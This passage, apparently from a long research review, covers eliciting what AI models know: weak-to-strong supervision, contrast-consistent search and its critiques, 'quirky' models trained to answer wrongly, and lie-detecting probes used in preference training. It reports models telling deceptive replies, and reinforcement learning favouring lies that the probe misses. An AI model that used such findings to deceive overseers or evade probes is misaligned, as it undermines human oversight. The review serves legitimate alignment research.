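In their experiments with simulated data and with molecules, the gain was about as large as the misfit. The real data did not meet the assumptions exactly. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit for all eight supervisors. But subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error was still useful for choosing between students, since the student with the lowest result also had the lowest actual error.

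The bound is attractive for supervising superhuman models because measuring the misfit doesn't require correct labels. But people would need to know whether the student's representation is better than the supervisor's. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in simulations, so that the "student" had the poorer representation, the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. A developer therefore could not tell from the misfit alone whether a model disagreed with people because it had found their mistakes or because it had made its own.

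The theorem also gives a reason to doubt that copying must keep falling as students grow, because a student with richer features may be better able to represent both the truth and its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this theory and likewise concludes that fitting the weak labels as closely as possible limits how far a student can surpass its supervisor.

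Moniri and Hassani (2025) describe more hopeful mechanisms in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which analyses simple models where a student surpasses its teacher. Sometimes the student's training keeps it from fitting every detail of the labels, or restrains it in a way that suits the true pattern better than the teacher's training did. A student can also learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and supply the harder ones from its own, broader pretraining. Concept-pointing relies on something like this last mechanism, so it needs a student that already has the harder features and has no easier way to fit the labels.

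### People's mistakes and small models' mistakes

Mistakes in human labels may well be easier for a strong model to copy than a smaller model's mistakes. OpenAI's large models had not been trained to predict a smaller model's answers, so their training did little to encourage features for doing so. But language models are trained to predict what people write, which is full of misconceptions, biased judgements and common slips, along with discussions of who tends to make them and why. A model that predicts such text well probably has some representation of what people get wrong, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say.

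Human mistakes are often systematic. A programmer reviewing code may miss the same kind of bug every time, especially if the code looks tidy and passes its tests. In OpenAI's experiments with artificial supervisors, student models copied systematic mistakes but filtered out random ones.

Hiring more labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people each misjudge 20% of programs. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three miss the same well-hidden faults, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. The student model is then trained on labels that agree perfectly and are wrong in a predictable way.

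One measure of how far two sets of mistakes overlap is *error consistency*:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed value is the share of questions that both labellers get right or both get wrong. The expected value is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent. For two labellers who are each right 80% of the time, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the observed value is 84%, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

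Goel and colleagues found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. They compared the models with one another, using an extended version of error consistency, a measure designed to compare image classifiers with people. Their finding is therefore not evidence about whether models are coming to share people's mistakes or avoid them.

Their work does show how similarity can mislead a checker. They had nine language models mark other models' written answers without access to the solutions. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, marked 71% of the answers from its 7-billion-parameter relative as correct, and 67% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the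 researchers corrected for accuracy. If human checkers have the same weakness, they would tend to approve a human simulator's answers because it makes the same mistakes they do.

Testing whether students copy human mistakes requires labels from people and a separate source of correct answers. OpenAI's reward-modelling task used people's comparisons of chatbot replies as the correct answers, so a student that copied their mistakes would have been marked right. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise the strongest models on questions that adults can mark. Children's mistakes would at least be human, although they may not resemble those of an expert reviewing a million lines of code.

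### Maia-2, a network trained to reproduce human mistakes

Such a test is possible in chess because websites have recorded huge numbers of moves by players of every strength, and chess programs can identify the mistakes. Maia-2 is a neural network trained on such records to predict the move a person would play, good or bad. It receives the position and the players' ratings, grouped into 11 levels from below 1100 (beginners) to 2000 and above (strong club players). Changing the rating makes the same network simulate a weaker or stronger player in the same position.

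Maia-2 is therefore literally a human simulator for chess moves. It shows that a network can learn to reproduce the mistakes of people at a chosen skill level, given enough examples, which supports the worry about imitation saliency. But it doesn't show whether a network that gives a human answer still represents the better one internally.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined two possible explanations for why Maia-2 blunders when it simulates a beginner. The network might represent less about the position, or it might represent the same things and use them differently. They used about 1.15 million positions from Lichess games in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest skill setting but chose the best move at some higher setting and every setting above that. They counted a move as a blunder if it cost the player more than 10 percentage points of winning chance.

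The researchers trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts that a program can check by rule from the current board, such as whether the piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders, or whether a knight is attacking two pieces more valuable than itself. Present and absent cases were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged about 96%, and the standard deviation across skill settings was only 0.57 percentage points for a typical concept. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest. When the simulated beginner overlooks a threat, a linear probe can usually still detect it from the network's activations.

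To test whether the network could use this information, the researchers also tried to recover better moves. They froze everything except the final linear layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move, and retrained that layer with the best moves as targets. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, then tested it on new positions involving the same concept.

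| Simulated rating | Best move before retraining | Best move after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

When the researchers trained the new layer only at the highest skill setting, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, which simulates beginners. A linear layer can only reweight the frozen network's activations, so those activations must already have contained the information that leads to the better move. In another experiment, the researchers left the layer unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. This raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

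So a network can output human mistakes without losing the information needed to avoid them. OpenAI's results weakly suggest the same. Linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% on the original large model and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, noticeably better than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier for a probe to read, even though the model's output did not make full use of them.

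This is somewhat encouraging for concept-pointing, but Jiao and colleagues recovered the information by retraining the layer on correct moves. They chose positions where Maia-2 already played the engine's best move at its highest skill setting, and used that move as the target at every setting. People supervising a superhuman model would have to point it at concepts using labels that contain their own mistakes. In chess, those labels would be the moves of weak players. Maia-2 already has a setting that imitates weak players, so a student could fit such labels closely by imitating them too.

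The researchers' choice of positions also keeps the result within human ability. Strong players' games were part of Maia-2's training data, much as human-level answers are part of a language model's pretraining text. When simulating a strong player, the network could already find the better moves that the researchers recovered, so they didn't have to elicit any idea missing from human play. The 172 concepts are simple too. They describe the pieces currently on the board, not plans that unfold over several moves.

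Recovery also depended on knowing which concept mattered. On positions where a different concept mattered, a layer trained for one concept did worse on average than the original network in every band except the lowest. A program identified the relevant concept and confirmed that the best move dealt with it. Someone who already knew that much about a position would need less help from the network.

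A closer test would fix Maia-2 at its highest skill setting and retrain the output layer on moves by players rated below 1100. If the retrained network played better than those players, that would be evidence that flawed human labels can draw out knowledge the labellers lack, at least in chess. In OpenAI's experiments, larger students copied the errors of small models less than smaller students did. Repeating the chess test with networks of several sizes would show whether larger ones also copy human blunders less, or copy them more.

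## Whether superhuman models will represent what is true apart from what people believe

A human simulator fits people's labels at least as well as a model that reports the truth, so labels alone may never rule it out. Some researchers have therefore tried to find what a model knows without using labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS).

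### Contrast-consistent search

CCS relies on negation. A statement and its opposite can't both be true, and one of them must be. The method has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true, but nobody tells the method which.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Without this normalization, the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the last word.
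4. Train a linear probe to turn the normalized activations into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the statement is true.

If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, the loss for that pair is:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas outputting 0.5 for both would give a loss of 0.25. To answer the question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives 0.85, meaning yes.

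A probe that gave 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one would have the same loss as a perfect probe. For each test set, the researchers chose whichever reading of the probe's output was more accurate, so CCS used one bit of information from the correct answers and could not score below 50%.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. So CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the two.

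The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most of the models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model scored 82.1% with the normal prompt and 83.8% with the misleading one. At least in that model, CCS was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to output.

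### The argument that CCS has no break at human level

In December 2022, Burns argued that success with a method like CCS should be better evidence about superhuman models than success with human labels. Labels become unreliable where human knowledge runs out, and so do methods that need them. CCS doesn't use labels, and its steps are the same for a question about cats as for one about whether an untested molecule will bind to a certain protein.

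This covers the method, but the model could still change at human level. Burns acknowledged this, guessing that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a person would say is true. A superhuman model might also represent what it has worked out for itself, and CCS would then have to find one and not the other. Burns also listed several things that the paper had not shown:

- that future models will represent the truth of a statement in a simple way when people don't know whether it is true
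- that existing language models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense
- that researchers can tell a model's beliefs apart from what a person would say
- that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge
- that CCS works on a model that is actively deceiving people
- that the method is ready for practical use

### Three worries about GPT-n

Burns imagined "GPT-n", a future model that still learns by predicting text but understands the world better than people do. It might, for example, predict future news articles very well. Burns saw three ways CCS could fail on such a model.

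The least serious was that CCS is unreliable. It sometimes did no better than guessing, but Burns regarded it as a prototype that could be much improved.

A deeper worry was that GPT-n might not connect its knowledge to sentences. MuZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has superhuman concepts with no link to language. GPT-n could similarly use its knowledge to predict text without computing whether a given sentence is true. In Burns's thought experiment responding to this worry, GPT-n is given a long list of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then a new question of the same kind. A good enough predictor should continue with another correct answer, and representing whether the earlier answers are true would help it do so. Burns put the chance that GPT-n will represent truth in a usable way at about 75–80%, counting cases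 where developers could easily bring this about with a suitable prompt or a change in training.

But nobody can write that list. In ordinary text, a model may predict the next word just as well by tracking what the most accurate authors would say as by tracking what is true, and Burns agreed that tracking authors was probably the default in many settings. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes today's models as encoding a simple notion of truth, namely agreement with the majority of examples in the training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites Joshi and colleagues as arguing that models learn from pretraining text to group truthful and untruthful speakers. Neither notion of truth obviously extends to questions that every author gets wrong.

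The remaining worry was that the probe would find human opinion instead of truth. GPT-n would still need to predict what people write, so it would presumably represent what they believe, and those beliefs are also consistent under negation. Burns guessed that GPT-n would have only a few "truth-like" features, meaning internal features that are consistent under negation, as truth is, but may track someone's opinion. It would often be useful for the model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but seldom whether Bill Gates would agree. Researchers could find one truth-like feature, search for another that was uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had them all. Picking the right one from eight takes three bits of information. Burns thought that even needing ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably not make much difference.

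### How many truth-like features there might be

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disagreed that models would have few truth-like features. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people can help a model predict text from the internet. Robert Huben, another critic, argued that because language models are so good at playing roles, they could hold hundreds of truth-like features that conflict in complicated, overlapping ways.

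The number could be far larger if features combine. Suppose people disagree about ten topics, and a model has a separate feature for each. A linear probe can add these features with either sign, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of opinions, each consistent under negation. With 100 topics there would be about 10³⁰.

A hundred well-chosen labels can pick out one candidate from 10³⁰, provided the candidates disagree about them. The main obstacle is separating the truth from the opinion of the best-informed people. Even with only two candidates, this requires the correct answer to a question that those people get wrong or cannot answer.

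Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth, or even belief. A probe could reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. It would give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The loss is zero because the two outputs always sum to one and one of them is always 0. The theorem does not show that a weighted sum of activations can compute this property, or that training would find such a probe.

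Their experiments show that training can find irrelevant properties. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

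Farquhar and colleagues next added a sentence saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes' outputs then matched Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They point out that the probes may not have been tracking an opinion, because checking whether the same word appeared twice would have produced the same outputs.

In a subtler experiment, the prompt implied Alice's answer through examples instead of stating it. The probe had to identify a text's topic, and in the examples Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so whether a probe gave the true answer or Alice's depended on chance. Other unsupervised methods mostly got these texts right.

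One of those methods is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most and doesn't use the CCS loss. Its predictions agreed closely with those of CCS on most texts. This suggests that CCS worked in 2022 because truth was the most prominent difference between the paired statements, rather than because of its rule about negation. If so, the argument from the absence of labels is weaker than it looks. The CCS procedure is the same above human level as below it, but its results depend on what is most prominent in the model, and that could change when informed opinion differs from the truth.

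Stricter tests of consistency might help, because a superhuman model's own beliefs might pass them more often than its simulation of a muddled person would. For example, a feature that marks "P" and "P implies Q" as true should also mark "Q" as true. But Farquhar and colleagues expect features for other agents' beliefs to pass such tests too, at least in powerful models. A simulated expert would be especially hard to rule out this way.

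### Questions that no person can answer

Burns proposed another way to tell the model's knowledge from human opinion, which is to ask about something only a superhuman model could know, such as whether an untested molecule binds to a protein. The feature for what a person would say should be close to 0.5, because people don't know the answer. The feature for what the model believes should be close to 0 or 1.

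One objection is that people are often confident and wrong, especially if they think they have all the relevant facts. The human-opinion feature would then indicate as much confidence as the model's own. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion. That seems a good but limited answer.

But the test can only eliminate candidates. If a feature stays near one half on such questions, it is not the model's confident knowledge. A feature that gives a definite answer may still represent what an astrologer or a fictional supercomputer would say, since both would answer any question. Burns considered one such case, a feature for what a misaligned AI would say, and made a rough suggestion to look for signs that the simulated AI registers when it is lying.

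The test also requires the probe's output to be near one half when the feature it reads has no answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that current methods don't ensure this. They mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC over 0.8. But in every method, less than 60% of the variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% would mean the method was about equally confident on both.

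CCS is particularly unsuited to unanswerable questions, since its loss penalises a probability of one half. Training on such questions would push the probe towards any feature that happened to give definite answers. Researchers would do better to train on ordinary questions and save the unanswerable ones for the test. Even then, the political results are only a warning, because people have strong views about politics but not about an untested molecule.

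### Pretraining leakage

The weak-to-strong experiments have a similar weakness, which is pretraining leakage. They also used questions whose correct answer is what a well-informed person would say, and OpenAI's researchers thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text had contained something close to their simple science questions. A student model that learned to give textbook answers would have scored as well as one that learned to report what it had worked out.

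A superhuman model may instead learn its most important knowledge without any text that states it, for instance through reinforcement learning. The researchers expected such latent knowledge to be harder to elicit. They also conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because a prompt should work best on tasks that the model predicts will appear in text. If they are right, the ease of prompting today's large models is a particularly poor guide to superhuman ones.

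Their image experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor avoids part of this problem. The students that outperformed AlexNet had learned from pictures without category labels, so weak-to-strong gains don't depend entirely on having seen the answers. But people can easily recognise the objects in those pictures, so the experiment still doesn't test anything beyond human knowledge.

### Quirky models

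In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give a wrong answer when they could give the right one. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, for example, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

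In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This resembles training a probe on cases that people can check, then using it on cases they can't check, with a model whose answers are wrong.

| Probe | AUROC on hard questions | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts | 0.53 | 0% |
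| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 | 75% |
| Trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts | 0.87 | 100% |

Averaged over the probing methods, recovery increased with the capability of the underlying model. It was also higher from the middle layers than from later ones, where probes sometimes followed the model's output. CCS's supposed advantage is that it can train on unlabelled hard questions, but here they made it worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions.

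The quirky models are the best evidence here that truth and a persona's answer can be separate inside a language model, because they can keep a readable representation of the right answer while outputting a character's wrong one. But Alice's answers are what any informed person would say, so a probe that found informed human opinion would have done just as well. Bob's mistakes were also artificial and were added by light fine-tuning after pretraining, whereas a model learns real human misconceptions during pretraining, alongside the facts.

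Heavier training might affect the representation itself. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of making a small adjustment, average recovery fell from 56% to 53%. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises work by Slocum and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can implant false beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, although beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle.

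A model may also not store truth and belief in separate places. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) studies Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using short stories in which a character is wrong about the colour of an object. It attributes the separation between belief and reality to how the models route information through a shared slot. If this holds more generally, a probe on that slot could read whichever answer the prompt called for rather than a fixed record of what is true.

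### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

The label-free method that Wen and colleagues published in 2025, internal coherence maximization, was much more accurate than CCS. It searches for a set of labels with a high value of:

score = α × predictability − contradictions

The method measures predictability by having the model estimate the probability of each label, given all the others as examples, and then adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. Labels contradict each other when, for example, they mark two different answers to the same problem as true. The constant α sets the balance between the predictability and contradiction terms.

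| Task | CCS | Internal coherence maximization | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

The method mostly gave correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This result distinguishes truth from popular opinion, but not from informed opinion, because people have also written down the corrections to these misconceptions.

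The blog-post test is stronger evidence, because the same method guessed the bloggers' gender better than the annotators did. But pretraining text contains many articles and posts whose writers state their gender or sign their names, and a model could learn from these how men and women tend to write. Few of the questions that matter in aligning a superhuman model have text that reveals the answer in this way.

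Whether the method improves with scale depends on the comparison. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and roughly matched them at 70 billion. The trend reversed when Wen and colleagues trained reward models and compared the method with production-quality human labels. With 5,000 examples each, the label-free version was slightly better for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels were better on average for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two hard test sets, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. Wen and colleagues still expect label-free methods to do better than human labels once models are broadly superhuman.

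The elaborate search may not be necessary. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) compares it with simpler methods. One of them puts a model's own guesses in a prompt as examples, has the model label the questions again, and repeats. According to Canavan and colleagues, this produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute. As with CCS and PCA, much of the success seems to come from the concept already being prominent in the model.

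Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when another concept is more prominent. They gave Llama 3.1 8B statements by politicians and others from a fact-checking website and asked whether each was factually correct. Apart from some combinations of many PCA probes, every unsupervised method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. So did a probe trained on labels for an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. That probe is a small case of concept-pointing, and training it on entirely correct labels did not keep it from tracking political leaning on these harder statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed normalizing activations differently to remove such distractions. Canavan and colleagues tried this on part of their tests and didn't think it changed their conclusions.

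The easy-task probe did better at finding malicious computer commands, and here its AUROC rose with model size, from 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter one. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe commands, no method that learned from those examples exceeded 0.75 on either model. The researchers knew this because they had correct labels for the test commands. Without those labels, they might not have noticed if a probe had found the wrong concept.

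## Lie-detecting probes on models of increasing size

The rise with model size that Canavan and colleagues saw on malicious commands also appears in larger studies of lie-detecting probes. Unlike contrast-consistent search, these probes learn from labelled examples of honest and deceptive text. In the stricter studies, a lie is a statement the model makes while believing it is false. To score a probe, researchers therefore need to know what the model believes, and they usually infer this from facts both the model and people know.

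### Using a probe to direct careful labelling

Preference training rewards a chatbot for giving replies that labellers prefer. If the labellers fall for plausible lies, the chatbot can learn to tell them, and having an expert check every reply would cost too much. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, proposed using a probe to choose which replies the expert checks. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tried the method on much larger models. It has four steps:

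1. Train a linear probe on activations from the model's middle layer, using replies labelled truthful or deceptive. Set its threshold so that it flags a chosen share of the deceptive ones, such as 99%. This share is the detection rate.
2. Run the probe on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one truthful and one deceptive. Send flagged replies to an expensive labeller who prefers the truth, and the rest to a cheap labeller who prefers a lie.
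3. Fine-tune the model on the preferred replies, and train a reward model on the preferences.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train the model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from its behaviour after step 3.

The researchers simulated both labellers with a points system. A lie that escaped the probe earned 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a flagged lie −1. They then chose the preferred reply at random, with these odds:

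P(truthful reply preferred) = e^(its points) / [e^(its points) + e^(the lie's points)]

An undetected lie wins with probability e² / (e¹ + e²), or about 73%, while a flagged lie wins only 12% of the time.

The replies came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples whose prompts give the model sensitive information. In one example, the information is that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. She asks the model whether the protest is in good shape. A deceptive reply praises the speakers and the media coverage without mentioning the leak. Anyone who reads the whole prompt can tell that this reply is deceptive, so humans can easily supply the labels.

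### Why undetected deception fell

At a detection rate of 99%, the share of replies that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The trend was robust at detection rates of 80% or more, although the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model. The trend was noisier in Qwen models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It was statistically significant at detection rates of 90% and 99%, but not at 70% or below. Cundy and Gleave had earlier compared Llama models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but their results varied too much between runs to show a clear trend.

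A 99% detection rate is compatible with 14% undetected deception because the figures describe different replies. During labelling, the probe flagged 99% of the prewritten lies. After reinforcement learning, which may have favoured lies that the probe misses, 14% of all the model's replies were undetected lies. The researchers also measured every trained model with the same fixed threshold, regardless of the threshold they had used for labelling.

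The improvement is weak evidence that larger models' lies are easier to detect, because the probes' AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was above 0.98 at every size and had little room to rise. A more accurate probe would hardly have changed the labels either. The comparison fixed the share of lies that the probe flagged, and truthful replies earned the same points whether or not the probe flagged them. At most, a better probe could have caught more of the trained model's lies at the end.

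Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used a regression to look for other explanations. How strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to honest replies and how often the model told undetected lies before reinforcement learning both predicted how much undetected deception remained after training. The two effects did not differ significantly in size in 12 of 14 sets of experiments. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies, which should have increased undetected deception; at higher rates, there was no significant trend. But larger models lied less before reinforcement learning, and the researchers think this offset the reward models' preference. They caution that the regression cannot establish causes.

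At a 99% detection rate, the simulated labellers preferred the truthful reply in about 87% of pairs. The fall from 34% to 14% may therefore be mainly because larger models learn honest behaviour better from mostly honest labels. That would be useful, but it would not show that a probe can identify deception more easily in a larger model.

### Accuracy near the ceiling

A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can gain at most 0.02, so its curve will look almost flat even if the model's representation becomes much clearer. Plotting the share of pairs that the probe ranks wrongly helps a little, because a rise from 0.98 to 0.995 cuts that share from 2% to 0.5%. But when errors are this rare, a few wrong labels can change the result.

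High scores can also hide a decline with model size. The near-perfect probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* did no better than guessing on the largest Gemma 3 model when it wrote in other styles, such as pirate talk or formal academic prose. In these styles, the probes did better on the 4-billion-parameter model than on either the 1-billion-parameter model (an average AUROC of 0.65) or the 12-billion-parameter one (0.61). The paper attributes the decline above 4 billion parameters to larger models following the style instructions more closely, which removed the superficial cues that the probes had relied on.

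Better training data mostly solved the problem. Probes trained on four of the eight styles averaged about 0.98 on the other four, at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. The choice of layer also mattered, since a probe on a newly chosen layer of the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 0.92 on those same four styles even when trained without the extra styles. The original decline was therefore due more to how the researchers built the probes than to what larger models represent.

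The labels in this study recorded whether the prompt told the model to lie, not whether the model lied. In 29–41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probes identified these as easily as the real lies, so they were probably detecting the instruction to lie. If such probes improved with model size, that would not show that lies become easier to detect.

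### Changes in the data

In the labelling experiments, the probes worked well only when their training data resembled the replies they had to judge. At a 90% detection rate, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama replies and 1.9% of honest Qwen replies. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues then trained probes on other data and used them on DolusChat:

| Probe's training data | Honest Llama replies flagged | Honest Qwen replies flagged |
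|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK, in which prompts pressure a model to deceive | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | not reported |

Out of 10,000 honest Qwen replies, the expensive labeller would have to check 190 with the matched probe and at least 4,300 with a probe trained on MASK. Models trained using the MASK probe showed about as little undetected deception as those trained using the matched probe. The MASK probe failed because it required so many more checks, when the reason for using a probe is to reduce the cost of labelling.

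The source of the training text also mattered. DolusChat's replies came from people or from other models. A probe trained on these replies, when set to catch a large share of lies, also flagged more than half of the truthful replies that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had written itself. Training the probe on the model's own replies greatly reduced these false alarms.

Using a probe on questions that people cannot answer would be another change in the data, because its labelled examples would still have to come from questions that people can answer. Developers also could not set the threshold reliably, since that requires known lies in response to the new questions. Nobody could tell whether a flagged answer was a real lie or a false alarm, though an expert can do this for DolusChat replies.

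A probe can become less accurate on harder questions even when those questions are well within human ability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements, such as one saying that Paris is in France. They then tested the probes on statements that take more steps to check, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany, or whether a sum with several operations is correct. The probes generalized much worse once checking a statement took a few steps. The counting questions used the same kind of facts about cities, so a lack of knowledge in the models is unlikely to explain the drop. The models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and probes on larger models might still work when checking takes more steps. But a superhuman model's most useful conclusions could take far more steps to check.

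Training a new probe on harder or stranger material may not fix this. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them, and trained new probes on the altered versions. Across ten models from four families, AUROC fell as the statements became less like pretraining text. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of statement, so the drop suggests that truth itself had become harder to read from the activations. Statements about things no person has discovered would probably also be unlike pretraining text, at least in content.

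### Other comparisons across model sizes

Other papers have compared models of different sizes. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) told models to argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on the negated versions. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) read truthfulness from a model's internal signals without training a probe.

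*Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, is the broadest comparison. They prompted 31 open models to lie about trivia and tested four lie detectors, two of which were probes. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Study | Models | Change as models grow | Source of correct labels |
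|---|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Accuracy rises from chance to 70–80% | Exam answer keys |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3.1, 7 to 70 billion | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 rise from none of six to all six | Well-known facts |
| *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* | Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | Accuracy rises from 70% to 78% | Benchmark answers |
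| Cooney and colleagues | 31 models, 2 billion to 1 trillion | Balanced accuracy rises with capability for all four detectors | Trivia answers that the model got right when not told to lie |
| Haller and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1 to 70 billion | AUROC may fall faster on altered statements | Benchmark answers |

People knew the correct answers in all of these studies. Some of the trends also have explanations other than size. In the exam experiment, larger models were better at arguing for a wrong answer when told to, which may have given the probes clearer examples of deception, although the researchers filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions. In the negation experiment, probes succeeded on no topics with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on four with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Those models are almost the same size, so better training probably accounts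 for part of the trend. The threshold for success, an AUROC just above 0.5, is also only slightly better than chance.

The results from Cooney and colleagues are harder to dismiss because they cover many model families and a wide range of sizes, and the scores were not at the ceiling. On GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models, the best detector that did not read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. The rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector, where 1 means the two always rose together. This is good evidence that prompted lies about familiar facts become easier to detect as models improve.

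### Lies that only the model's beliefs reveal

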